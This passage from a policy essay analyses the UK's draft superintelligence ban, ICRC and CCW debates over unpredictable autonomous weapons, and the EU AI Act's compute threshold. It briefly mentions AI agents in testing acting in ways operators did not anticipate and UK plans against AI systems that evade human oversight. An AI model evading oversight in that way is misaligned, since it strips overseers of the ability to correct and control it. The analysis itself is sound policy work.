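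The clause also fits the ordinary meaning of superintelligence poorly. It might cover a hacking system that could only shut down police and military networks. It would exclude a system that outperformed every living scientist but could not resist the authorities. An earlier definition, in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, covered systems that can "autonomously compromise national security", but clause 3 does not require the system to act by itself. A tool that a foreign government uses to evade British intelligence could therefore count as a superintelligence.

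The draft makes it an offence to develop, deploy or operate such a system. A regulator who waited for proof that a system could defeat the police would act too late, so the draft also regulates three kinds of precursor.

### Resources, skills and accelerants

| Precursor | What it is | What the Home Secretary must specify | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | A measurable input essential to building superintelligence | Compute | Designated suppliers record who gets how much and file returns |
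| Skill | A capability whose growth suggests that superintelligence is near | Cyber-attack, human manipulation, acquiring money, developing high-risk technology | Developers must take prescribed precautions against improving it |
| Accelerant | A research goal that would make superintelligence much more feasible | Automated AI research and development | Pursuing it intentionally is an offence |

The draft contains no compute threshold. It uses compute to start record-keeping, where a false alarm costs some paperwork.

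The skills are narrower than the traits in the US bill. The manipulation skill requires being able to get people to do seriously harmful things, so playing a convincing liar in a detective story would not count. The system must also possess each skill "independently", with no meaningful human direction of the important steps. This makes the skills easier to test, because an evaluator can start the model and leave it alone. But the requirement also excludes a model that could not design a biological weapon alone, even if it could greatly help a trained biologist who directed the work.

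For automated research, the bill's ban depends on the developer's conduct. It covers research by AI systems with "material autonomy", which means that a system shapes the agenda, designs or methods and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A laboratory could therefore legally let models triple its rate of progress if a person approved each stage. Like the approval rule suggested for Casar's skinny bill, this test would avoid disputes over the meaning of "greatly", but approval could become a formality.

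### How an unintended skill becomes a crime

A developer who deliberately improves a listed skill is the easiest to convict. Clause 7 treats any activity designed to produce a "material improvement" in such a skill as facilitating superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. A security firm might train a model to break into computer networks so that its clients can find and fix vulnerabilities. On a plain reading, the firm would commit an offence punishable by up to life imprisonment, however far the model was from threatening the state. The clause also binds the Crown, so the government's own AI Security Institute might breach it by fine-tuning a model to test how well it could attack.

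If nobody intended the improvement, the prosecution has to prove recklessness. It begins by showing that the improvement was material, which under clause 13 means that a person with relevant expertise would consider it "a meaningful increase" in the system's capacity, on the evidence reasonably available at the time. Under clause 8, a material improvement raises a presumption that the developer's activities carried a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or facilitating its development. The court then asks whether the developer failed to consider that risk properly, or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so.

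English criminal law usually treats defendants as reckless only if they were aware of the risk. Clause 8 would also cover a developer who never gave the risk "due consideration", which brings the offence close to negligence.

### A coding model that learns to break in

Suppose a company trains a new version of its software-writing model on programming exercises, aiming only to make a better assistant for programmers. It then tests the model on 100 tasks that each require breaking into a simulated office network without human help. The old version succeeded in 20% of the tasks, and the new one succeeds in 45%.

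The prosecution can easily show that the test measures a listed skill, because clause 5 describes breaking into networks unaided. It can also rule out luck, because with 100 tasks, chance alone would very rarely produce a 25-point rise. If the test had only 20 tasks and the model went from 4 successes to 9, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

Whether the improvement was material is harder. Two qualified evaluators might reason as follows.

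- **Evaluator A** compares the scores as the company recorded them. The success rate has more than doubled, and an attacker could now expect to get into nearly every second network on the first try. She calls the increase meaningful.
- **Evaluator B** notices that the company tested the new version with better software tools. He gives the old version the same tools and it scores 38%. That leaves a rise of 7 points, which could well be luck. He also finds that every network the new version broke into had a flaw that its owner could have patched years ago. He does not call the increase meaningful.

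Neither evaluator has made a mistake, since Evaluator A is assessing what the company's product can newly do and Evaluator B is assessing what the training added to the model. Clause 13 refers to the "AI system's capacity" but does not specify whether the tools are part of the system. A third evaluator might suspect that the jump is an artifact of the metric. If each break-in takes eight steps, a rise in reliability from 82% to about 90% per step is enough to produce the whole jump.

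The draft refers to "a person" with relevant expertise. If this means any qualified person, the prosecution needs only one evaluator who thinks the increase is meaningful, even if nine others disagree. If it means a typical expert, the jury has to decide which witness is typical. The second reading is fairer and is probably what the drafters meant, but developers would have to guess which reading a court would adopt.

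Regulations could make the test firmer by setting a threshold, such as a rise of 15 points. However, clause 13 treats such thresholds as evidence of a material improvement, but "not conclusive evidence". The company could exceed the threshold and still call Evaluator B as a witness, and a rival whose model improved by 10 points could still be prosecuted. Developers therefore have no safe limit, but they also can't train a model to improve by 14 points and claim immunity. The drafters gave developers less notice of what is prohibited in order to make evasion harder.

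They also did not specify the baseline. If the company had saved a version of the model every week, each might have scored only a point or two higher than the last, and no single increase would look meaningful, even though the score would have risen from 20% to 45% over six months. A court would have to choose whether to compare a model with the previous week's version, the last one released, or whatever existed when the law came into force.

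### What the developer can answer

Once the jury accepts that the improvement was material, the presumption establishes the substantial risk. The company would reply that a model that gets into 45% of poorly maintained office networks is far from able to defeat the armed forces. That argument is strong on the facts, but clause 8 does not state that a defendant may rebut the presumption. The next subsection, about ignoring prescribed precautions, applies "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", and a prosecutor could argue that the drafters deliberately left those words out of the presumption. Since the European Convention on Human Rights protects the presumption of innocence, a British court would probably still allow the defendant to rebut it.

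The prosecutor could also reply that the risk need only be one of *facilitating* the development of superintelligence, and that a better hacking model might help somebody else build it. On a broad reading of "facilitating", almost any progress would qualify, and the company could hardly ever rebut the presumption.

The case would then depend on what a reasonable developer would have done. The court must consider how foreseeable the risk was from the information available to the company, and whether the company ignored warnings or test results. The company could produce a forecast, based on smaller models, that the score would stay below 25%, and could show that it removed hacking tutorials from the training data. The prosecution might produce an email in which an engineer predicted that improving the model's programming would also improve its hacking.

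The company would struggle to claim that the link between the two skills was a surprise. Clause 13 requires the Home Secretary to make regulations about abilities that are not themselves precursor skills but are likely to improve one. Programming is the obvious example, since it is likely to improve a system's ability to carry out cyber-attacks. If the company ignored those regulations, that failure alone would be enough to prove recklessness unless it had evidence to the contrary.

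Clause 8 requires the court to consider extra precautions that were meant to prevent the development of superintelligence, but to disregard those that only manage the resulting risks. Filtering the training data would therefore count in the company's favour, but teaching the finished model to refuse hacking requests probably would not, even though this might do more to protect the public.

The company's conduct after the test matters most. If it stopped training and reported the result, a jury would probably accept that it had acted reasonably, because the forecast gave it no reason to expect 45%. If the managers ordered another month of the same training after reading the result, they could no longer rely on the forecast, and a court could treat each further day as a separate offence. The draft therefore makes an unforeseen skill mainly a reason to stop training, although the developer has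 to trust a jury to agree.

An individual engineer has a further defence if she shows that she did not intend to take part in the offence, could not reasonably have known she was doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. She might meet the first two conditions but fail the third because she never asked to see the test results.

### Is the design workable?

The scheme has some advantages over a fixed list in a statute. The Home Secretary can revise the precautions as testing improves, without a new Act. Before setting them, he or she must lay before Parliament a statement of the threat models, which explain how a developer's work could improve a dangerous skill. The statement must give evidence that the precautions are adequate and restrict no more than the threat models require, and the minister must review it at least every six months. Few laws require a minister to publish the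 reasoning behind a prohibition in this much detail.

The draft also sensibly requires regulations that protect those who report accidents and can show that they took prescribed measures. This protection weakens the incentive to avoid testing. But the Act would come into force three months after royal assent, while the minister would have six months to make the regulations. A developer who discovered a dangerous skill before the regulations were made might have no protection for reporting it.

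The presumption is the weakest part because it depends on how much a model has improved, not on how capable it is. If a start-up raised its model from 1% to 10% on the hacking test when other companies' models already scored 90%, an expert could easily call that a meaningful increase in the system's capacity, yet the start-up would have added nothing to the danger the country faces. A company whose model rose from 90% to 92% might escape the presumption. A sensible amendment would apply the presumption only above a stated level of skill.

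The low threshold matters more because the penalties are severe. Individuals face up to life imprisonment, and companies face fines of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. On conviction, the court must order the relevant model weights to be forfeited and normally destroyed. A judge can give a light sentence in a borderline case, but an engineer deciding whether to run a test cannot count on one. The uncertainty over whose expert opinion decides materiality is also in tension with the foreseeability that Article 7 of the Convention requires.

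Some of the draft's cross-references are wrong, including a few that affect these offences. Clause 13 defines "material" only "for the purposes of this section", so the definition does not strictly apply to the presumption in clause 8. Clause 8 refers to clause 5, which defines the skills but not a material improvement. A court would probably borrow the definition from clause 13, though a defendant facing life imprisonment would argue against it. Clause 18 sets the penalty for pursuing an accelerant by referring to clause 14(1), which does not exist. Clause 20 attaches the fine for ignoring precautions to clause 13(7), but that subsection contains the minister's duty to review the threat models. A competent drafter could correct these errors in an afternoon without changing the bill's design.

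A less prominent power in clause 29 deals with unexpected capabilities better than the criminal offence does. The Home Secretary can order a developer to stop using a system for up to six months if he or she reasonably believes that a precursor skill has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security. The developer need not have done anything wrong, and commits an offence only by disobeying the order without a reasonable excuse. In the coding example, the company would learn what the law required before anyone could punish it. The minister would still have to judge what level is dangerous, but must give evidence for that judgement and consider whether a milder measure would be enough.

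### The government's position

The government opposes the bill, which has little chance without its support because private members' bills get little parliamentary time. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures on national security. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to change his mind, according to Stan. Sobel has argued that the bill would "compel the government to reckon with" the danger, and the bill could do this even if it doesn't pass.

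Ministers prefer to regulate AI where people use it. In a written answer of September 28, Lord Wood of Anfield said that existing regulators would oversee most AI systems "at the point of use" (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This works well for a hospital's X-ray software, because a health regulator understands the harm a missed pneumonia can do, but less well for a model that is dangerous before anyone has bought it. The day before Sobel introduced his bill, the AI minister told Parliament that AI agents had recently acted in ways their operators "had not anticipated", and that all the incidents arose in testing or development (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). He thought that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. If he is right, the case for requiring those practices is stronger than the case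 for banning the models.

The government also doubts how much one country can achieve alone. It rejected a separate proposal for an emergency "kill switch" because blocking a model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC. The objection partly applies to Sobel's bill, since a company could move its research abroad. But the draft would cover a project if a substantial part of the work took place in Britain, even if the chips were in Texas, and it would oblige the government to seek an international ban.

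On October 12, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would explore changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with AI systems that evade human oversight, and would look at how to report near misses. In a speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that early laws to protect child workers achieved little until Parliament created factory inspectors in 1833. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that within days the government had proposed a clause giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

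Inspectors could settle some of the factual disputes in the coding example by running both versions of the model with the same tools. They would still need authority to act on what they found. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed a "power to stop" among the gaps in British safeguards (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). Parliament could fill that gap with a provision like clause 29 and leave out the presumption and the life sentences.

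## The proposal to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain (ICRC, 2021). This would make unpredictability itself a ground for a ban. Under the British draft, by contrast, behaviour that developers have not fully specified brings a system within the law's scope but does not make it illegal.

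The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and strikes targets without human intervention after someone activates it. The weapon compares what its sensors detect with a stored target profile, such as the shape and heat of a tank, and fires when the two match. The person who activates it therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, when, or where. Such weapons do not require AI. Some warships already carry systems that shoot down incoming missiles this way, and a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon.

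The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. It would restrict the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long armed forces may use them.

### The law the ban would build on

The ICRC bases its proposal on an existing ban in international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how parties to a war may fight. IHL prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that soldiers cannot direct them at a specific military objective or cannot limit their effects as the law requires. The ICRC reasons that a commander who cannot anticipate what will trigger a strike can neither direct the weapon nor limit its effects. Nor can anyone explain afterwards why the weapon hit a particular person, which makes it hard to hold somebody responsible. A longer ICRC paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), compares using such a weapon to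 firing blind.

The second basis is a duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. According to the ICRC, a reviewer must be satisfied that the weapon is lawful in its normal or expected use, which is impossible if its workings are opaque. The state must also repeat the review if the weapon changes in a way that affects how it selects or strikes targets, including through machine learning.

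A weapons review handles uncertainty better than a criminal law does. Under the US superintelligence bill, a prosecutor would have to prove that a system displays a dangerous trait, so the developer would benefit from any doubt. A state reviewing a weapon should keep it out of service if doubts remain. But the state that wants the weapon also conducts the review, usually in secret, and no outside body can overrule it.

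### The machine and the setting

Engineers can explain how pressure sets off a landmine, but nobody can know who will step on it. The ICRC accepts that all autonomous weapons have some of this unpredictability, which comes from their surroundings and grows when they operate for longer, over wider areas or among more people. Machine learning adds a different kind, because people may be unable to predict how the weapon itself will respond, wherever they use it.

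The setting alone can decide whether an attack is lawful. Suppose a drone built to attack troop carriers recognises 95% of those it passes and mistakes 1% of civilian lorries for them. Using it could be lawful on a desert front but unlawful on the main road out of a besieged city.

| | Desert front | Road out of the city |
|---|---|---|
| Troop carriers in the area | 20 | 20 |
| Civilian lorries in the area | 2 | 3,000 |
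| Troop carriers struck, on average | 19 | 19 |
| Civilian lorries struck, on average | 0.02 | 30 |
| Share of strikes that hit civilian lorries | 0.1% | 61% |

The drone and its error rate are the same in both places. In a similar example in its 2026 paper, the ICRC considers activating a weapon against troop carriers an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to set it off.

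However, the commander on the city road can predict the result quite well. She should expect to destroy about 30 civilian lorries, and that expectation makes the attack unlawful under the ordinary rules against indiscriminate attacks. A ban on unpredictable weapons would not prohibit the attack, because the drone does what its tests showed it would do.

If the drone adjusts its target profile during the mission based on what it has seen, the 1% error rate may be wrong by the second day, because that rate describes the drone as it left the factory. The ICRC thinks weapons like this would probably be indiscriminate by nature, which would make them illegal everywhere.

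That conclusion may be too broad, because a simple limit can sometimes restrict what an opaque system does. A ship's gun might use a neural network to pick out incoming missiles, with a separate lock that stops it firing at anything slower than sound. Even if nobody could explain why the network chose one object over another, the lock would keep the gun from firing at fishing boats and airliners. The ICRC's 2021 wording covers weapons with unpredictable *effects*, so it could allow this gun. The 2026 paper refers to a weapon's "functioning and effects", which might include it. The ICRC could reply that if the gun did hit a civilian aircraft, investigators would need to understand how it worked to establish who was at fault. That is a good reason to require records of each engagement, but a weaker reason to ban a gun that is so unlikely to hit civilians.

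### What "sufficiently" could mean

No autonomous weapon is perfectly predictable, so how many weapons the ban would cover depends on how "sufficiently" is interpreted. In 2026 the ICRC explained that users must be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", but someone still has to decide how much certainty is reasonable.

A treaty could set a maximum failure rate, as the 1996 rules on landmines did. States adopted those rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They require anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to be designed so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. Two laboratories could test the same batch and expect similar results. But the requirement only limits how long mines stay dangerous and doesn't affect whom they kill during that time. According to the ICRC, most states decided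 that such restrictions were not enough, and in 1997 they agreed to ban anti-personnel mines entirely.

Proving an autonomous weapon's failure rate also takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon picks the wrong target in fewer than one engagement in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 engagements in a row without an error. The result applies only to conditions like those in the test, and an enemy will try to create different ones, for instance by feeding the sensors false signals.

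The test could instead be whether the weapon has performed well enough in realistic trials. A second reviewer can read the trial record, which can separate results at night, in rain or among civilian traffic. Reviewers would still have to judge how well results from one town predict performance in another.

The third possible test is whether the commander can foresee the weapon's effects. This is closest to existing law, which already requires commanders to assess an attack beforehand. The ICRC expects them to understand the weapon's sensors, its target profile and its likely errors, and to account for every strike it might make while active. But a commander who has trained with a weapon for a year may foresee effects that her replacement cannot. The test would therefore have to depend on what a reasonable commander could foresee, which is hard to judge when armies have little shared experience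 of weapons that learn.

Users can foresee a weapon's effects without knowing the outcome of each strike. The ICRC is sceptical of swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with each other, partly because users can predict their behaviour only as probabilities. Artillery crews also work with probabilities, since they know roughly how widely their shells will scatter but not where the next one will land. Their estimates are useful because the scatter stays much the same from one battle to the next. It is difficult to show that probabilities from a swarm's trial still hold when the enemy and the surroundings change.

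A workable treaty could combine the last two tests by forbidding commanders to use an autonomous weapon in any type of setting where it has no adequate test record. Officials could agree on whether a record exists, but they might still disagree about whether it is adequate, or whether a suburb and a city centre are the same type of setting.

The ICRC's other proposed ban, on autonomous weapons that target people, has a clearer trigger. The 1997 landmine treaty bans mines designed to explode when a person approaches or touches them, and an inspector can usually identify such a mine by examining it. An inspector could similarly check whether an autonomous weapon's target profile describes people or vehicles. This check would be less reliable because the profile is software, which an army could replace after the inspection.

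### Testing without a named ban

The US Department of Defense regulates the same weapons without declaring any class of them illegal. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must show through realistic tests that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator.

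Most new autonomous weapons that could kill people also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces receive them. Some human-supervised defensive systems are exempt from this extra review. If a weapon's behaviour changes, including through machine learning, it must be tested again.

Autonomy therefore triggers scrutiny. The directive's terms are as vague as "sufficiently", but named officials apply them to a particular weapon and can give its developer an answer before anyone uses it. But the department judges its own weapons, and its deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, which is when a commander is most likely to want an untested weapon. Other countries also cannot check whether the officials applied the test strictly.

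### The wording in Geneva

An international rule would have to work for states that distrust each other. The 128 parties to the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade, and must decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on a "rolling text". Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised the text repeatedly, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a version from November 2024 and several from 2025.

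By the end of 2025, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) contained a milder version of the ICRC's ban. It would prohibit using such a weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires in the circumstances. The words "predictable" and "explainable" do not appear in the text, even in the square brackets that mark disputed wording.

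This clause differs from the ICRC's in two ways. It applies to a particular use of a weapon, so the drone could be legal in the desert and illegal on the city road. It also takes its threshold from existing law, so the drafters don't have to define "sufficiently", but states can keep interpreting that law differently.

Other parts of the December text concern the weapon itself. States "should" ensure that it cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. This is one of the more practical provisions because an engineer could check whether a weapon learns after launch, although "significantly" is a matter of degree. In March, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked in its statement *Box IV* (2026) for the text's separate list of reviews and tests to become binding.

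The draft already included the predictability terms when the experts met for their last session. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), Mexico welcomed the "introduction" of predictability, explainability and traceability on September 2, 2026. It also wanted realistic simulations, because tests should reflect the unpredictability of real combat. A United Nations transcript from the same day records another delegation's warning that the terms have separate technical meanings. That delegation thought a weapon should be "sufficiently or adequately" predictable and explainable to inform human judgement. The requirement could rule out any weapon that sometimes misses if it lacked such a qualifier, but adding one returned the drafters to the ICRC's problem.

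The next day In den Bosch presented a revision, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript. He acknowledged that some delegations did not think certain terms, apparently these, were agreed concepts in IHL or had a shared interpretation. He kept the paragraph because many others valued it, and added an explanation of what the terms required. He also changed a duty to ensure that people understand a weapon into a weaker duty to ensure that they *can* understand it.

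He replaced words such as "substantially", which he found ambiguous, with "material". Mexico and Belgium had objected to "substantial" the day before. "Material" is hardly more precise, as the British draft's test of "material improvement" shows.

In den Bosch deleted a paragraph that, in the December version, told states not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but he feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Without that paragraph, a state could more easily build an unpredictable weapon and postpone the question of whether using it is lawful.

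The United States said its remaining concerns were mainly about legal accuracy. It wanted the text to state existing law correctly and clearly mark anything that went beyond it, since the participating countries belonged to different treaties. This distinction matters because a state that accepts predictability as a requirement of existing law might have to withdraw weapons it already uses. Russia objected more broadly at a later meeting that month, covered in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. It saw no convincing case for new preventive restrictions or prohibitions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control.

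The experts adopted their report by consensus on September 4. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. In den Bosch's summary of the agreed elements included a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, but did not mention predictability or explainability.

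### The decision of November 2026

The parties to the CCW met in November to decide what to do with the report. More than 100 states wanted a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The push failed on November 21 because of Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to the United States as well. Reuters (2026) reported in March that both countries had argued that existing law was enough.

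The conference instead agreed to start developing rules under a much weaker mandate. Bot Mutiny reports that the conference asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, but left open whether it will be legally binding.

States still have to settle whether a weapon can be illegal for being unpredictable, how much predictability is enough, and whether anyone other than the state that owns the weapon will judge whether it meets that standard. The CCW works by consensus, so any party can block an answer it dislikes. States that want a stricter law could negotiate one outside the CCW, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

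## The EU AI Act: a capability standard with a compute number attached

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already regulates AI models with a capability test about as vague as the ICRC's "sufficiently". It places extra duties on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, if they carry "systemic risk". But the drafters attached a number to the test, so most developers can find out whether the duties apply to them by counting arithmetic operations.

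### Capabilities that match the leaders

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition applies whether or not the developer foresaw the capabilities, so applying it doesn't require evidence of what the developer expected.

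The definition makes a model's status depend on how it compares with other models. Suppose a model leads every benchmark in March, and several newer models overtake it by December. On a literal reading, it no longer has high-impact capabilities, although it can still do everything it could do in March. The definition also leaves open how many of the leading models count as "most advanced", and how to classify a model that leads in programming but lags in biology.

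Article 51(2) lets most developers skip these questions by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. In Coenen's fairground, the equivalent would be a sign that admits only "mature" riders and presumes that anyone over five feet tall is mature. Developers above the line avoid the cost of interpreting a standard, which Kaplow thought was the main expense of having one.

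*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), notes that a model below the compute threshold can also carry systemic risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate a smaller model as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. The table applies these provisions to three invented models.

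| Model | Training operations | Ability and use | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 10²⁵ | Two years behind the leaders | The Act presumes systemic risk, and the developer can contest it |
| B | 8 × 10²⁴ | Equal to the leaders | It meets the definition, but no presumption applies |
| C | 5 × 10²⁴ | Behind the leaders, with 20,000 business customers in the EU | The Commission may designate it for its impact |

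The compute threshold wrongly covers Model A and misses Model B. Model B's developer must therefore apply the vague capability standard and judge for itself whether its model matches the best ones, including rivals' models that it can test only from the outside.

### Notifying the Commission, and arguing back

Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the test, or once the developer knows that it will. Developers can know this early because they plan their computing in advance. For a standard language model, a common approximation is:

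training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold. Cutting the text to 8 trillion tokens lowers the total to 9.6 × 10²⁴, which is under it. Kennedy's "bad man" can use the same formula to work out how much text to leave out to avoid the threshold.

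A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue in its notification that the model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer of Model A, for example, could submit benchmark scores far below those of the leading models. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk category. The burden of proof therefore falls on the developer, which holds the test results. The Act is less clear about a highly capable model that its developer considers harmless, because the presumption concerns capabilities but the rebuttal concerns risk.

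The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this decision. Some concern inputs, such as the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data and the amount of computation. Others concern what the model can do, including its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The last two concern reach, and the Annex presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model has 10,000 registered business users there.

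The Annex gives the criteria no weights, so a developer in Model B's position cannot calculate the answer, and two officials might disagree about how far a high score for autonomy makes up for a small data set. The Act has a single body decide, which prevents two regulators from reaching opposite results on the same model but doesn't make the criteria clearer. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

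Designation is still a reasonable way to handle unexpected capabilities. If testers discover that a model below the compute threshold can break into hospital networks, the Commission can designate it from then on. The developer learns of its new duties from a decision addressed to it, much as it would learn of a stop order under clause 29 of the British draft.

### Duties for models, bans for uses

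A model with systemic risk is still legal, but Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it, including by attacking its safeguards, and to assess and reduce the risks. The developer must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Even if the Act wrongly covers Model A, its developer can keep selling it.

The EU can still ban a particular model. The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Under Article 93, it can also require a developer to withdraw or recall a model. The compute number triggers scrutiny, but officials have to base any withdrawal on what they found out about that model.

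The Act's outright prohibitions, in Article 5, mostly depend on how a system is used. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer its workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The same software might be lawful in market research. An inspector can check where and why a company installed it without asking whether anyone can explain its outputs. Other prohibitions in Article 5 are vaguer, such as the one on manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. A ban on a use can therefore be hard to apply too, but regulators and courts have an actual use to examine.

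The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the regulation postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems by 12 to 16 months and extended the list of prohibited practices from eight to ten, but rolled back nothing already in force. The new bans cover "nudifying" tools and the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). Both took effect on December 2. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025).

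### How well compute tracks capability

Computation is easy to count and hard to manipulate. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* calls it a useful proxy because models tend to become more capable as developers use more of it. The paper also warns that computation is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. Each substitution adds error. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations for general models but at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Its drafters evidently thought that biological models could be concerning with a thousandth of the computation.

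The total also depends on which operations are counted. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10²⁴ operations on the main training run, 2 × 10²⁴ on fine-tuning and 1.5 × 10²⁴ on generating synthetic data to train on. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, just over the 10²⁵ threshold, but without the synthetic data it would be 9 × 10²⁴. A recital in the Act settles this by including both synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Once a law specifies what to count, two accountants with the company's records should get nearly the same total.

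Outsiders have no such records, because the leading developers keep these figures secret. Anthropic partly disclosed its own on December 4, 2026, when its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the figures, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also clarified that the figures include the training that follows the main run, according to a forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A commenter in the thread noted that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more.

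California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The disclosure means that most of the year's Claude models fall below this threshold, even though legislators set it to identify the frontier. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and may still cover many of them, although Kaplan's statement does not put any particular model above 10²⁵.

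Better algorithms will keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put scores from many benchmarks on one scale and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If an ability needs C₀ operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it needs:

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

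An ability that needs 10²⁶ operations now would, at the sixfold rate, need 10²⁶ / 36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, in two years. The next table also includes a slower, threefold rate because such estimates are uncertain.

| Years from now | Operations needed at sixfold gains | Operations needed at threefold gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
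| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

The compute needed for the ability falls below the EU's threshold after about 15 months at the sixfold rate, and after a little over two years at the threefold rate. Either way, the threshold goes out of date faster than most legislatures amend their laws. The calculation assumes that gains are the same for every ability, which is unlikely, so a regulator couldn't use it to predict when a particular ability will cross the threshold.

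### Which way to move the number

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for reasons such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, which they can extend to six. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 2.4 in those six months.

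How quickly the threshold can be changed may be less of a problem than which way to move it. If the aim is to catch every model that can, say, break into a hospital network unaided, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. It may have to rise as more companies can afford 10²⁵ operations if the aim is to catch only the most advanced models. Article 3(64) compares models with the most advanced ones, which suggests raising the threshold. But a model that was dangerous two years ago does not become harmless because better ones exist. Kaplan's disclosure is also a practical argument against a large increase, since a threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026.

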